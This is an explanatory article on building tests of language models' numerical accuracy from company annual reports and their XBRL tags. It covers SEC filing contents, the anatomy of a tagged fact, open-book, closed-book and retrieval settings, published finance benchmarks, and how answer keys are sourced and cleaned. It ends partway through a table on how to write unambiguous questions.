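# Using company annual reports to test the numerical accuracy of language models

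## What an annual report discloses and why its figures can serve as an answer key

Company annual reports can be used to test how accurately language models read, recall and calculate with numbers. A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The tester picks a figure that a company has published, such as its 2025 revenue, asks the model for it and compares the reply with the published number. In an open-book test, the model gets the report, or pages from it, along with the question. In a closed-book test, it gets no document and must answer from memory. In a search setting, the model or its retrieval software must first find the right report or passage.

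A test of numerical accuracy needs an answer key, a set of reference answers for scoring the model's replies. For most subjects someone has to write the key by hand, but companies have already produced most of this one, because the law requires them to publish audited accounts every year and, in many countries, to attach machine-readable labels to the figures. How far a tester can trust the key depends on what companies must disclose, who checks it and what the labels contain.

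### Who has to file, and what the report contains

An annual-report filing is the yearly report that a listed company must submit to a regulator. In the United States, this is usually Form 10-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Foreign companies registered with the SEC generally file Form 20-F instead, and certain Canadian companies file Form 40-F. Some unlisted companies must also file, for instance those with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record.

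*Counts of Reporting Issuers Subject to the Securities Act of 1933* (Ivanov, Pessin and Sheen, 2025) reports that 8,351 issuers filed an annual report in 2023: 7,243 on Form 10-K, 953 on Form 20-F and 155 on Form 40-F. The total includes 768 issuers of asset-backed securities, which are pools of loans or similar assets, and 570 shell companies with little or no activity. A tester who samples from the list without screening it will therefore draw some filers with no useful revenue figure. PLI's *SEC Publishes Updated Market Statistics* (2026) gives a newer total of 7,754 issuers for the first quarter of 2026. The two totals are not strictly comparable because the method in the SEC's *Reporting Issuer Statistics* uses a rolling four-quarter window and includes amended reports.

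The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* goes through the form item by item. Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A its risks. In Item 7, management discusses the year's results in its own words. Item 8 holds the audited financial statements, and most of the answer key comes from there. Three of them are the primary statements:

- The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a single date.
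- The income statement runs from revenue through costs to profit over a period, usually a year.
- The cash flow statement traces the cash that came in and went out over the same period.

US companies add a statement of changes in stockholders' equity. The notes that follow explain the statements and break down their totals, for example revenue by business segment or debt by the year it falls due. Companies normally present three years of annual statements side by side, though smaller ones may present two. The same figure therefore reappears in later filings, occasionally with a different value after a restatement, which is a company's correction or revision of a number it has already reported.

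A filing may also contain figures that depart from the official accounting rules (in the US, Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, or GAAP), such as an "adjusted" profit that leaves out restructuring costs. The company must show how each one differs from the closest GAAP figure. A tester could confuse the two, because "profit" in the opening pages and "net income" in Item 8 can be different numbers even when both are correctly reported.

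### Who checks the figures

Management prepares the report and has first responsibility for it. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatements or omissions, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A misstatement or omission is material if its size or nature could sway a reasonable investor.

An independent auditor then examines the financial statements. Most audit reports give an "unqualified opinion", which means the auditor believes the statements fairly present the company's position under the accounting rules. The opinion provides what auditing standards call "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. Auditors test samples of transactions rather than recomputing every entry, and they plan the work around a materiality threshold, often starting from about 5% of pre-tax profit. For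 a company that earns $120 million before tax, that is $6 million, so a $2 million error in revenue could remain after a competent audit.

The SEC sets which topics a 10-K must cover and how to present them, and it must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years. But it states in its guide that it "does not vouch for the accuracy" of a 10-K.

### The anatomy of a tagged fact

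XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language, is a format that attaches a machine-readable label, period and unit to each reported figure. It is used in 65 countries, according to *FINTAGGING* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025). SEC rules dating from 2009 require it for financial statements. At first, companies produced a readable document and tagged a copy of the data in a separate file. Under 2018 rules, they moved to inline XBRL, which places the labels inside the readable document. One file then serves both people and software, as the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) explains. The last phase-in period ended in September 2021, according to the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure*.

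An invented example shows what a tag adds. Harrow Tools, a fictional American manufacturer, prints "1,284" in the revenue row of its income statement, in the column headed 2025. Above the table stands the caption "in millions". Behind the printed digits, invisible to somebody reading the page in a browser, sits markup along these lines:

```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
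  unitRef="USD" scale="6" decimals="-6"
  format="ixt:numcommadot">1,284</ix:nonFraction>
```

Together these attributes make one tagged fact.

| Part | In the markup | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | us-gaap:Revenues | The accounting item, here total revenue |
| Printed number | 1,284 | The digits on the page |
| Unit | USD | US dollars |
| Scale | 6 | Multiply by 10 to the power of 6 |
| Period | FY2025 | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
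| Breakdown | None | The whole company, with no segment or region |
| Sign | No sign attribute | A positive number |
| Stated precision | decimals = −6 | Accurate to the nearest million |
| Machine value | Computed | 1,284,000,000 |

Software obtains the machine value by removing the comma, multiplying by the scale and applying the sign:

$$1{,}284 \times 10^{6} = 1{,}284{,}000{,}000$$

Harrow's revenue is stated to the nearest million dollars, so the figure before rounding lay between $1,283.5 million and $1,284.5 million. The reported value is still $1,284 million.

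The scale can also be negative. In a worked example in XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 1*, the formal specification of the format, a depreciation rate printed as 15% has a scale of −2 and becomes 0.15. Accountants usually print a loss in brackets, but the brackets must stay outside the tag, and a separate sign attribute makes the value negative. If Harrow had lost $37 million, the tag would enclose only the 37.

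The scale attribute is a separate entry from the printed caption "in millions", and the person or software preparing the filing has to get both right. Dates work in much the same way. XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), a primer on the format, explains that column headings are normally ordinary page text, while the period of a fact comes from a separate record known as a context. The tag therefore gives explicitly what a reader has to infer from the table's layout, such as "millions" and "2025". Tags are useful for testing in large part because a model that reads only the page must make the same inferences. A model that takes the caption for "in thousands" and answers $1,284,000 has made a scale error, meaning that its digits are right but the size of the number is wrong.

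The same figure can also be tagged more than once. Companies typically report net income on both the income statement and the cash flow statement, and tag it in both. If Harrow reported revenue as $1,284 million in one place and $1,284.3 million in a note, the data would hold two values, 1,284,000,000 and 1,284,300,000, for the same concept and period. The format requires software to keep both when the values differ, whether because of rounding or a mistake, so an answer key built from tags can contain two answers to the same question.

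In the US, the eCFR's *§ 232.405 Interactive Data File submissions* requires companies to tag their complete financial statements, including all notes, for every period presented. The tagged data must reflect the same information as the readable filing. Within the notes, companies must tag each amount separately, whether it is a sum of money, a percentage or another number. There are exceptions, however. For example, the law firm Cooley reports in *New SEC Interpretations re Interactive Data* that SEC staff do not expect a separate tag for the price in a note that credits higher sales to a "$1.99 pancake special". The rule does not list management's discussion in Item 7 among the material to be tagged, so a figure that appears only there has no tag to check against.

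A company must label each figure with a concept from the taxonomy, the official dictionary of concepts for an accounting standard. If no standard concept's definition fits, the company creates its own, called an extension concept. *Financial Numeric Extreme Labelling* (Sharma, Khatuya and colleagues, 2023) counted 20,323 standard concepts in 2021. Its dataset excludes extension concepts, which keeps answers comparable between companies but omits whatever a company considered unique to itself.

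### Why filings suit evaluation

The most obvious attraction of annual reports is how many numbers they contain. Wang and colleagues extracted 261,457 tagged numbers from 142 Form 10-K filings, about 1,840 per filing, covering 3,953 different concepts. Sharma and colleagues collected 142,922 tagged numbers from sentences alone. PolicyRisk's *SEC Eyes Extension for Interactive Financial Data Filings from 8,000 Firms* cites an SEC estimate that 8,218 filers add 36,981 tagged submissions a year, an average of 4.5 each, though this includes quarterly reports and registration documents as well as annual reports. Each year's new reports contain numbers that no model trained before their publication can have memorised, which is important for closed-book tests.

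Hand-made answer keys take longer to produce than tags, and they also contain errors. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, used 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports from 22 countries, with reference answers written by people who worked full-time for several weeks under no time pressure. A later check led him to revise 67 answers that were incomplete and 15 that contained claims the source text did not support. Tags have mistakes too, but they come with the filing, so collecting them takes almost no work. However, they are not designed for testing. Wang and colleagues point out that companies tag for compliance, and had to filter the raw data before using it as a test.

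Inline XBRL also makes each answer traceable, because the tag surrounds the printed digits. A tester who doubts an item can open the filing and find the number alongside the row, column and caption that a model would have been given. With the older separate files, the tester has to match the data back to the page, where a number such as 1,284 may appear more than once.

Reading these documents is difficult in ways that resemble real work. Some of the reports in Spörer's collection run to more than 700 pages, with tables that continue across pages and the same quantity repeated in a summary, a primary statement and management's commentary. People also act on the figures, since share prices move when companies publish results and analysts base price targets on the reports. The SEC's staff note that investors increasingly use machine learning on such data, and that tools now exist for querying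 XBRL data in ordinary language. A model that gets a figure wrong by a factor of a thousand can therefore mislead someone who is about to buy or sell shares.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers often call the answer key the ground truth. For a figure in an annual report, that phrase can mean the number printed in the document, the value in the tag, or the business's true amount. All three usually agree, but they can differ, as Harrow's revenue shows.

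If the preparer enters a scale of 3 instead of 6, the page still shows 1,284 in millions, but the machine value becomes 1,284,000. A tester who scored answers against the tag would then mark a model wrong for reading the page correctly and answering $1.284 billion. An audit may not catch the error, because US rules do not require the auditor to examine the tags. According to the SEC's guide to its issuer statistics, staff cannot guarantee the accuracy of filings or of inline XBRL data.

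Suppose instead that the tag is right but Harrow has booked $40 million of sales in 2025 that belong to 2026. The page and the tag both show $1,284 million, but the revenue Harrow earned under the accounting rules was $1,244 million. A model would be marked right for copying the page and wrong for working out the true amount. Even without any error, many reported figures depend on management's estimates, such as how long a machine will last or how many customers will not pay, and for these there may be no single true amount.

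Tests built on filings normally measure whether a model's answer matches the printed page or the XBRL tag. Spörer's annotators read the pages, so his key follows the printed report. Wang and colleagues built theirs from tags and had financial analysts check a sample. Either choice is defensible if the tester states it. If a model sees only the readable document, the printed figure is the fairer standard, though tags are a convenient way to collect it. If a model queries the XBRL data directly, the tag is fairer because that is the data the model had. A score of 95% against either standard does not mean that the model is right about companies 95% of the time, if only because auditors are not obliged to find errors below a certain threshold. A tester may mark $1,283 million wrong for being a million short, even though the accounts could contain a larger undetected error.

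### The alternative of synthetic documents

A tester can avoid the gap between page and tag by inventing the documents. A program chooses the figures and then writes them into a page, so the answer key is exact. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark*, the company's own test of how well models extract names, dates and numbers from investment documents, works this way. It generates each PDF in one of five layouts, including a newsletter with cards, a set of formal financial statements and a long report with an appendix. Since the documents are new and contain no real fund data, a model cannot have memorised the answers. The exact key also lets Mantle count scale errors, wrong signs and rounding errors separately.

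The main weakness of the synthetic documents is that their five layouts cover little of the variety in real filings. Each company formats its reports differently, and a caption such as "in millions, except per share data" may appear a page away from the number it applies to. A program that writes tidy documents will probably produce tables that are easier to read than these, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well on real filings. Synthetic documents are better suited to isolating one difficulty at a time. For example, a tester can print the same table in thousands and then in millions, and check whether the model's answers change as they should.

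## Choosing which numerical ability to test

Suppose a tester asks a language model for Harrow Tools' revenue in 2025, which was $1,284 million. The model could answer correctly by remembering the figure, reading it in a table, searching for it or adding up smaller figures. The tester controls which of these abilities the question measures by choosing what to give the model along with the question.

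### One question, five abilities

The same revenue figure can serve in five different tests. Harrow has two segments here, hand tools and power tools.

| Ability | What the model receives | What the tester asks | Real use it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Nothing (closed-book) | What was Harrow's revenue in 2025? | Someone asks a chatbot without attaching a document |
| Reading | The income statement, or the whole filing (open-book) | The same | An analyst uploads a report and asks about it |
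| Finding | Access to many filings, a database or the web (search setting) | The same | A research assistant takes questions about any company |
| Calculating | A note giving hand tools $812 million and power tools $472 million, with no total | The same | An analyst works out a figure that the company does not print |
| Checking | The same note, plus an income statement that gives revenue as $1,248 million | Are these figures consistent? | An accountant reviews a draft before publication |

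Closed-book tests take the least work to run because there are no documents to prepare, and they measure how accurate the answers are when users attach nothing. When an answer is wrong, the tester usually cannot tell whether the figure was missing from the training data or the model failed to retain it. An answer of $1,190 million, Harrow's revenue for 2024, suggests that the model mixed up the years, but it does not show whether the model could read Harrow's income statement. The score also depends on which companies the tester chooses, since a large company's revenue appears in many news articles and a small company's may appear only in its filing.

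Wrong answers are easier to diagnose in an open-book test, where the model is given the relevant document. If the correct answer is $1,284 million and another column on the page shows $1,190 million, a model that answers $1,190 million probably read the wrong column, while an answer of $1.284 million is a scale error. A model may still know a famous company's revenue without using the page. The order of the document and the question can also affect accuracy. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, with whole filings. The model answered 79% of questions correctly when the question came after the filing, but only 25% when the question came first.

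A search test is closest to how financial research assistants work, but its score reflects the search tools as well as the model. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked 500 questions, each with a single figure as its answer. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got 90.8% right with access to a structured financial database and 19.8% with web search alone. The web tool returned only snippets of pages, and in 55% of cases the model found relevant information but did not reach an answer. The 19.8% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model reads numbers. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which supplies the database, but their explanation for the gap is plausible.

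In the calculating test, an answer of $812 million would mean that the model left out power tools, and $1,274 million would mean that it added wrongly. Such a test goes beyond copying, but it mixes arithmetic with reading and accounting knowledge. If a model gives the wrong profit margin, it may have taken the wrong profit figure, used the wrong definition or divided incorrectly. In *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) had their question writers set out each calculation as a short program, so a tester can compare the steps as well as the result. They warn that a model sometimes reaches the right number by chance, and that a tester who compares steps can reject a valid alternative method.

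A model checking accounts may miss an error or raise a false alarm. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) took the accounts of 43 large American companies and altered one number in some of them. In nine of fourteen model runs, the model reported errors in 95–100% of the unaltered accounts. Those models would have looked excellent on a test with only altered accounts, so a checking test needs correct accounts as well. Rounding also affects the result. One model raised no false alarms and caught every error in unrounded figures, but it caught only 79% after Panda rounded the figures as real statements do.

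A model can also act as an LLM judge, checking another model's answers. *FinVerify* (2026) reports that such a judge accepted 120 of 190 incorrect answers to multi-step questions, but rejected 247 correct answers in a different test based on XBRL filings.

A model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. In *FinanceQA* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model scored 86% on conceptual questions, 42% on basic analysis and 2% on tasks that required assumptions about missing information. Its overall score of 49% does not show these differences. A tester should therefore choose the ability that the intended use requires, and report a separate score for each if it requires more than one.

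### Separating retrieval from reading

Many search systems split filings into short passages and store them in a searchable database called a vector store. The system then retrieves the passages closest in meaning to a question and gives them to the model. A score of 50% could mean that the system retrieves the right passage only half the time and the model reads perfectly, or that the system always retrieves the right passage and the model misreads half of them. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, although the first calls for a better search index and the second for a better model. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) makes the same point about answer scores in general.

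Testers usually use a correct-page run, also called an oracle run, to separate a model's ability to find figures from its ability to work with them. They ask the same model the same questions but supply the page that contains the answer. The answer key must therefore record where each figure appears, which inline XBRL makes easy. Islam and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with 150 questions. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparison is still a good example to follow.

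| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Passages from one store of all 360 documents | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Passages from a store of the right filing only | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The whole of the right filing | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The right page | 85% | 15% | 0% |

Later papers often cite the result in the second row, that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of the questions. Most of these failures were questions it did not answer. Given the right page, the same model got 85% right, so most of the failures came from retrieval. Restricting the search to the right filing raised accuracy by 31 points, and supplying the page raised it by another 35. The failures on the remaining 15% of questions must come from mistakes in reading, calculation or the answer key.

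Llama 2, a model from Meta, also scored 19% with the shared store, but it gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions and left only 11% unanswered. A user would find these two systems very different, because a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing one.

Comparing the runs question by question is more informative than comparing totals. If the search system answers $1,190 million for Harrow and the model gives the correct $1,284 million when given the page, retrieval probably caused the error. If both runs fail, either the model made a mistake or the answer key is wrong, though retrieval may also have failed. Occasionally only the search run succeeds, in which case the model may have remembered the figure, guessed it or found it stated more clearly elsewhere.

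The gap between the runs can overstate how often retrieval fails, because supplying a single page also removes distracting text. *Fin-RATE* (2026) separates cases where the system never retrieved the evidence from cases where it ranked the evidence too low or surrounded it with misleading passages. If the right page was among the retrieved passages, a model better at reading them might still have found the number.

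*FinQA* contains an early example of the problem, with two different estimates of how many errors retrieval caused. Its best system answered 61.24% of questions correctly, and 70.00% when Chen and colleagues supplied exactly the facts needed. By that measure, retrieval caused about 23% of the errors (8.76 points out of 38.76). But when they examined 50 errors by hand, they attributed only 15% to retrieval. Irrelevant facts retrieved alongside the needed ones may explain part of the difference, although 50 cases are too few to be sure.

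A log of the retrieved passages helps with these cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a simple rule:

- If the passages lack what the answer needs, retrieval failed.
- If they contain it but do not support the model's answer, the model failed.
- If they contain it and do support the answer, a person should check the answer key and the judge.

The rule correctly identified the cause of 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. Real errors are likely to be messier, since several things can go wrong at once.

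When testing agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions such as searches, there may be no single correct page. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for each stage of the work. One task asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the US and Canada as a share of all US social media advertising revenue. An agent earns 20 points for identifying the two sources, 50 for extracting the right figures and 30 for calculating and reporting the answer, 72.45%. This scoring also identifies correct answers that lack complete evidence, which made up 17.48% of correct answers across 15 models.

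### From short excerpts to agents that search

The early benchmarks tested reading and calculation on short excerpts. For *FinQA*, eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about single pages from the reports of large American companies. The average page had about 690 tokens (words or parts of words). Chen and colleagues left out tables with more than 20 rows and pages with more than one table.

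*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions on 2,757 excerpts, each with a table and at least two related paragraphs. An answer must include the right scale to count as correct. The best systems of 2021 scored 61% on *FinQA*, compared with 91% for human experts. On *TAT-QA*'s main measure, which gives partial credit, the best systems scored 58 and human experts scored 91.

Neither test could measure whether a system finds the right report. One *FinQA* question asks for the net change in tax positions in 2014 without naming the company, so a system given the page can answer it, but one that has to search can't tell which report it needs. To fix this, *T²-RAGBench* (2025) used a language model to add details such as the company and year to questions from *FinQA* and two related datasets. According to *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), experts who checked a sample found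 that only 7.3% of the original questions had a single possible answer when read without their page, compared with 83.9% after rewriting. About one in six rewritten questions was still ambiguous, so even a perfect system could lose points.

*FinanceBench* moved to whole filings in 2023, with 10,231 questions about 40 companies and some filings as long as 250 pages. This made retrieval part of the test, but only within a fixed collection of documents, and no question compares two companies. Its overall score also combines different abilities. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted 141 of the benchmark's public questions and found that 53 call for a single figure and 47 for a complex calculation. For *FinanceBench*, Islam and colleagues also graded all 2,400 model responses by hand, which is too slow for routine use.

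Some researchers have since taken their answer keys from tags, as Panda did through the SEC's Company Facts service, which supplies XBRL data to software. Others have tested agents that must find their own sources. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) has 928 questions for such agents, 30% of which need more than one source.

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use *FinanceBench* to test agents. They warn that the software around a model can become tailored to a benchmark's formatting. For example, in one collection of US Treasury documents, a table directly follows 95% of the lines that state a unit. An instruction to look for the unit just above each table would raise the score there, but might not help with documents laid out differently.

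### Expert-written or generated questions

Experts write questions that somebody might actually ask. For *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025), three financial specialists wrote 565 questions on 45 filings from 29 companies, and two more experts helped review them. One question asks how NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio (operating income divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. To answer it, a model has to supply the formula, find four numbers and calculate that the ratio rose from 16.1 to 128.3. Other questions compare companies or ask about business risks.

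*SECQUE* supplies the relevant pages, so it does not test whether a model can find them. It provides each set of pages in four formats, which lets a tester check whether table layout affects the score. Because many answers are explanations rather than single numbers, Ben Yoash and colleagues score them with an LLM judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 75% of 124 answers, which the researchers chose from questions on which automated judges disagreed. Some answers marked wrong on such questions will therefore be correct.

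Expert questions are also expensive and slow to produce. Chen and colleagues paid about $2 per question, or roughly $16,600 in all, and needed eight weeks. Harder questions take more effort. Wang, Xiang and colleagues accepted only 9.78% of their candidate questions, which implies that they considered about 1,250 to obtain 123.

Generated questions cost much less each. For *FinanceBench*, two annotators extracted just over 2,300 figures each, and software inserted these into templates to make 7,983 questions. Kim and Huang had a language model write each question from a database entry and an image of the source document with the figure highlighted. A tester can trace every answer to a particular cell, which is harder when the answer is an expert's written judgement.

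Automatically generated questions tend to be repetitive or oddly precise. One of Kim and Huang's questions is about a medical company's amortization of intangible assets within operating expenses. Few users would word a question that way, and a model that handles such wording well may do worse on a vaguer question. A badly worded template also spoils every question built from it.

Questions generated from templates are not always easier. Islam and colleagues found that models usually did worst on the template questions, but GPT-4-Turbo did best on them when it had the whole filing. Part of the difficulty seems to have been finding the right financial statement.

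For a simple item such as Harrow's revenue, generating questions from tags is better, because an expert can add little. Expert questions are worth writing when the task involves judgement, such as choosing a suitable ratio or reconciling several sources. A test can include both kinds but should report their scores separately. Template questions make up 78% of *FinanceBench*, so a random sample would have measured mainly how models handle templates. Islam and colleagues instead drew 50 questions from each of its three types for their 150-question test.

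## Turning tagged filings into questions and answers

To build a test from tagged filings, a tester decides which companies and years to cover, samples their filings, extracts facts and discards the ambiguous ones. The tester then puts the remaining facts into question templates and chooses which pages the model will see. Finally, the tester adds some questions that cannot be answered from those pages and freezes the set so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

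Filing-Evidence, a test from November 2026, is small enough to follow through all of these steps. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, took the latest 10-K and the latest 10-Q (the quarterly report) of 45 large American companies, and turned the inline XBRL facts in these 90 filings into 1,000 questions. They form eight groups of 125:

- current figures in the main statements
- earlier figures in the main statements
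- a single quarter as against the year to date
- tables in the notes
- business segments
- numbers in sentences
- units and per-share amounts
- figures that do not appear on the pages supplied

### Choosing companies and filings

Nandula's 45 companies are less than 1% of the 7,243 issuers that filed a 10-K in 2023. Other tests use similarly select groups. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses XBRL filings from the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, and *FAITH* (2025) covers 453 companies from the S&P 500. Large companies are convenient because they are well known and their filings are easy to find, but models' scores on those filings may not carry over to filings from the thousands of smaller companies.

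One reason is that large companies mostly report in millions, while many small ones report in thousands or single dollars. If nearly every filing in a test is in millions, a model that assumes millions without reading the caption will still get the scale right. Large companies' filings can also make the test harder, since they tend to be longer and have more segments that a model could confuse.

In closed-book tests, models are much more accurate about larger companies. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models for the revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies in years from 1980 to 2022. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Testing only the largest companies would therefore have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on the rest.

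Smaller companies can also drop out later, when the tester discards incomplete records. Nair and Shraga (2026) report in *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* that missing data affects more than 70% of firms, and that excluding those firms biases a sample against small ones. Requiring every company to report all the items in the test similarly biases the sample against whole industries, such as banking, because banks rarely have inventories. It is better to drop the missing item and keep the company.

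A tester can reduce these biases by dividing the population into bands, by size or country for example, and drawing from each. Kim and Huang gave American and other companies equal chances of selection and got 271 questions about American companies and 229 about the others, covering 41 countries in all. Their "US" group includes foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges, so it reflects stock market more than nationality. Spörer balanced his reports by size, country, industry and year as far as the available material allowed. Equal bands let a tester compare large and small companies, but a tester who wants an average for all filers must weight each band by its real share of the population.

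For past years, the tester should sample from a list of companies made at the time, because today's index leaves out those that have since gone bankrupt or been taken over. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by including companies that had left the market.

The rule for picking filings should be precise enough for someone else to repeat the selection. Nandula set a cut-off date of 15 November 2026 and used each company's latest report of either kind up to then. Of the 90 filings, 89 dated from that year, which also makes memorised answers less likely. The rule should also specify how to handle companies that have filed both an original and an amended report.

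### Where the answers come from

Answers can come from the tags inside the filing or from other sources. The SEC also distributes XBRL data through its Company Facts service and as bulk files. XBRL International runs filings.xbrl.org, an index of inline XBRL reports, most of them European. S&P Global sells Compustat, a database of company accounts. People can also read the reports and write down the answers.

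Only some of these sources preserve a figure as the company first reported it. Apple's 2021 annual report shows "other" financing cash flows of −$126 million for 2020, while its 2022 report shows $754 million for the same line and year. Martin (2026) explains in *Reclassified to Conform* that Apple had moved $880 million of proceeds from issuing shares from a separate line into "other". Both figures were correct when filed. If the answer key contains $754 million and the model receives the 2021 report, the tester will mark a correct reading of −$126 million wrong.

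| Source | Coverage | Figures as first reported? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline XBRL in the filing | All tagged facts, including segments and extension concepts | Yes | Free, but needs extraction software |
| SEC Company Facts | Standard concepts for the whole company, across its filings | Yes, if the tester selects the original filing | Free |
| SEC bulk data sets | Primary statements, with or without notes, from 2009 | Yes | Free |
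| filings.xbrl.org | Mainly European reports, with gaps | Yes, but originals and amendments are hard to tell apart | Free |
| Compustat | Standardised accounts of more than 80,000 current and former companies | In some formats | Subscription |
| Human annotators | Anything printed in a report | Yes, if they read the original | Highest cost per answer |

Company Facts is the quickest source for simple items. Users need no account or key, and new filings normally appear in under a minute, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*. Company Facts includes only facts that use a standard taxonomy and apply to the whole company, so it would include Harrow's total revenue of $1,284 million but not the $812 million from hand tools.

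A related SEC service, Frames, returns one figure per company for a chosen concept and period. That helps when comparing companies but is risky for an answer key, because Frames takes the figure from the latest filing. For Apple's "other" line in 2020, it would return the revised 754. Frames also matches periods approximately, counting any period of 335 to 395 days as a year.

The bulk files preserve the data "as filed". The SEC's *Financial Statement Data Sets* cover the primary statements and come out quarterly. Its *Financial Statement and Notes Data Sets* add the notes, now come out monthly, and are about five times as large (633 megabytes against 122 for the first quarter of 2025). In December 2024, the SEC added breakdowns that appear on the face of the statements to the smaller set and identified them in a new "segments" field. Older software that ignores this field could report one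 product's revenue as the company's total. The SEC warns that extracting the data may have introduced errors in addition to any already in the filings.

European filings use the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), which is also based on inline XBRL but requires less detailed tagging. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 90 companies' 2025 reports in English, French and Greek. They note that ESEF requires individual tags mainly in the primary statements, while a single tag can enclose a whole block of text in the notes. A tester who wants figures from the notes will therefore usually need human annotators.

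XBRL International's *About filings.xbrl.org* lists several further problems. The index is incomplete and lacks some countries, and many of its filings contain validation errors. One company may have several reports for the same year, in different languages or because it submitted an amendment. The index does not record how these reports are related, and their numbers show only the order in which they were added. A tester who does not check could include the same report twice or mistake an amendment for the original. There are currently no restrictions on using the data.

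Compustat has by far the longest history, with annual North American data back to 1950, but its figures don't always match those in company reports. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *WRDS COMPUSTAT February 2026* (2026) gives the example of UPS, the delivery company, whose operating profit fell sharply in 2007 because of a $6.1 billion pension charge. Compustat reclassified the charge as a special item, which removed it from operating profit. An analyst comparing years may prefer the adjusted figure, but a test that used it would mark a model wrong for copying the profit from UPS's report.

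Compustat preserves original figures in some formats but not others. Its standard annual data come from the original filing and any amendments, while a condensed annual format uses restated figures going back up to ten years. In the North American quarterly data, restated income-statement figures overwrite the originals. A separate product, Snapshot, keeps every version with its dates. Testers usually get access through a university subscription. UNC Kenan-Flagler, for example, limits access to the university's students, faculty and selected staff (*COMPUSTAT Snapshot*).

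A database query can also return several records for the same company and year. Compustat's *Selected Popular Questions (Repeatedly Asked Questions)* recommends filtering by data format and consolidation level, among other fields. It also warns against treating a blank as zero, because the company may not have disclosed the item or may have combined it with another.

Human annotators can cover figures that have no tag. Nair and Shraga annotated 347 passages from 10-K filings, recording the year, the value and whether the value applied to the whole group. Even for cash they needed detailed rules, such as one for rejecting the balance at the beginning of the period. Annotation is slow, and took Spörer several weeks of full-time work, so it makes most sense for sentences, untagged notes and checking a sample of automatically collected answers.

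The tags in the filing itself are the best starting point for an open-book test on American filings. They preserve the original figure, include segments and show exactly where on the page the answer is.

### Extracting facts and discarding ambiguous ones

For each fact, Nandula stored the value, unit, scale, period, any breakdown and the line on which the number appears. All of these are needed to tell similar facts apart. In an example Martin gives from Tesla's 10-K for 2021, automotive leasing revenue of $1,052 million in 2020 carries a general tag for revenue from customers. Only the attached context identifies it as leasing, so a program that selected facts by tag alone would treat it as a figure for the whole company.

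The tester next compares facts that share a concept, period, unit and breakdown. If two values differ only by rounding, as with Harrow's 1,284 and 1,284.3, the tester can keep the one on the page the model will see. If the second value were 1,248 instead, one of the two would probably be wrong, and the tester should discard the item or investigate it.

Kim and Huang excluded about 9% of their database at this stage. They removed values that software had tagged without human checking, as well as calculated values, such as second-half results obtained by subtracting first-half results from full-year results.

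*FAITH* takes its numbers from management's untagged discussion in Item 7. It uses three language models to judge whether each number can be determined from the surrounding text and tables, and keeps only those that all three accept. This filter takes little effort and removes many unanswerable questions. It probably also removes some difficult but answerable ones, which would make the test easier than working with the filings themselves.

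The tester must also decide how many questions of each kind to keep. Detailed breakdowns far outnumber totals such as revenue, so a random draw would consist mostly of obscure items. Kim and Huang first chose one of six categories and then a figure within it, using weights that limited the number of breakdowns. Nandula used equal groups, so his overall score gives segments as much weight as current figures in the main statements, although users may well ask about those current figures more often.

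### Writing a question with one answer

Harrow's revenue tag, together with the company's name and the filing, supplies everything needed for a question:

> What was Harrow Tools' consolidated revenue for the fiscal year ended 31 December 2025, in millions of US dollars, according to its 10-K for that year?

The answer is 1,284. "Consolidated" means the figure covers the parent company and its subsidiaries together. Suppose the filing also gives revenue of $905 million for the parent alone, and next year's 10-K restates the 2025 total as $1,270 million. If the question left out any one of four details, another answer would also be defensible.

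| Detail left out | Other defensible answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1,190 | The 2024 figure is in the next column |
| Consolidation level | 905 | The parent company is also called Harrow Tools |
| Unit | 1,284,000,000 | This is the same amount in single dollars |
| Filing | 1,270 | The later 10-K has a restated figure |

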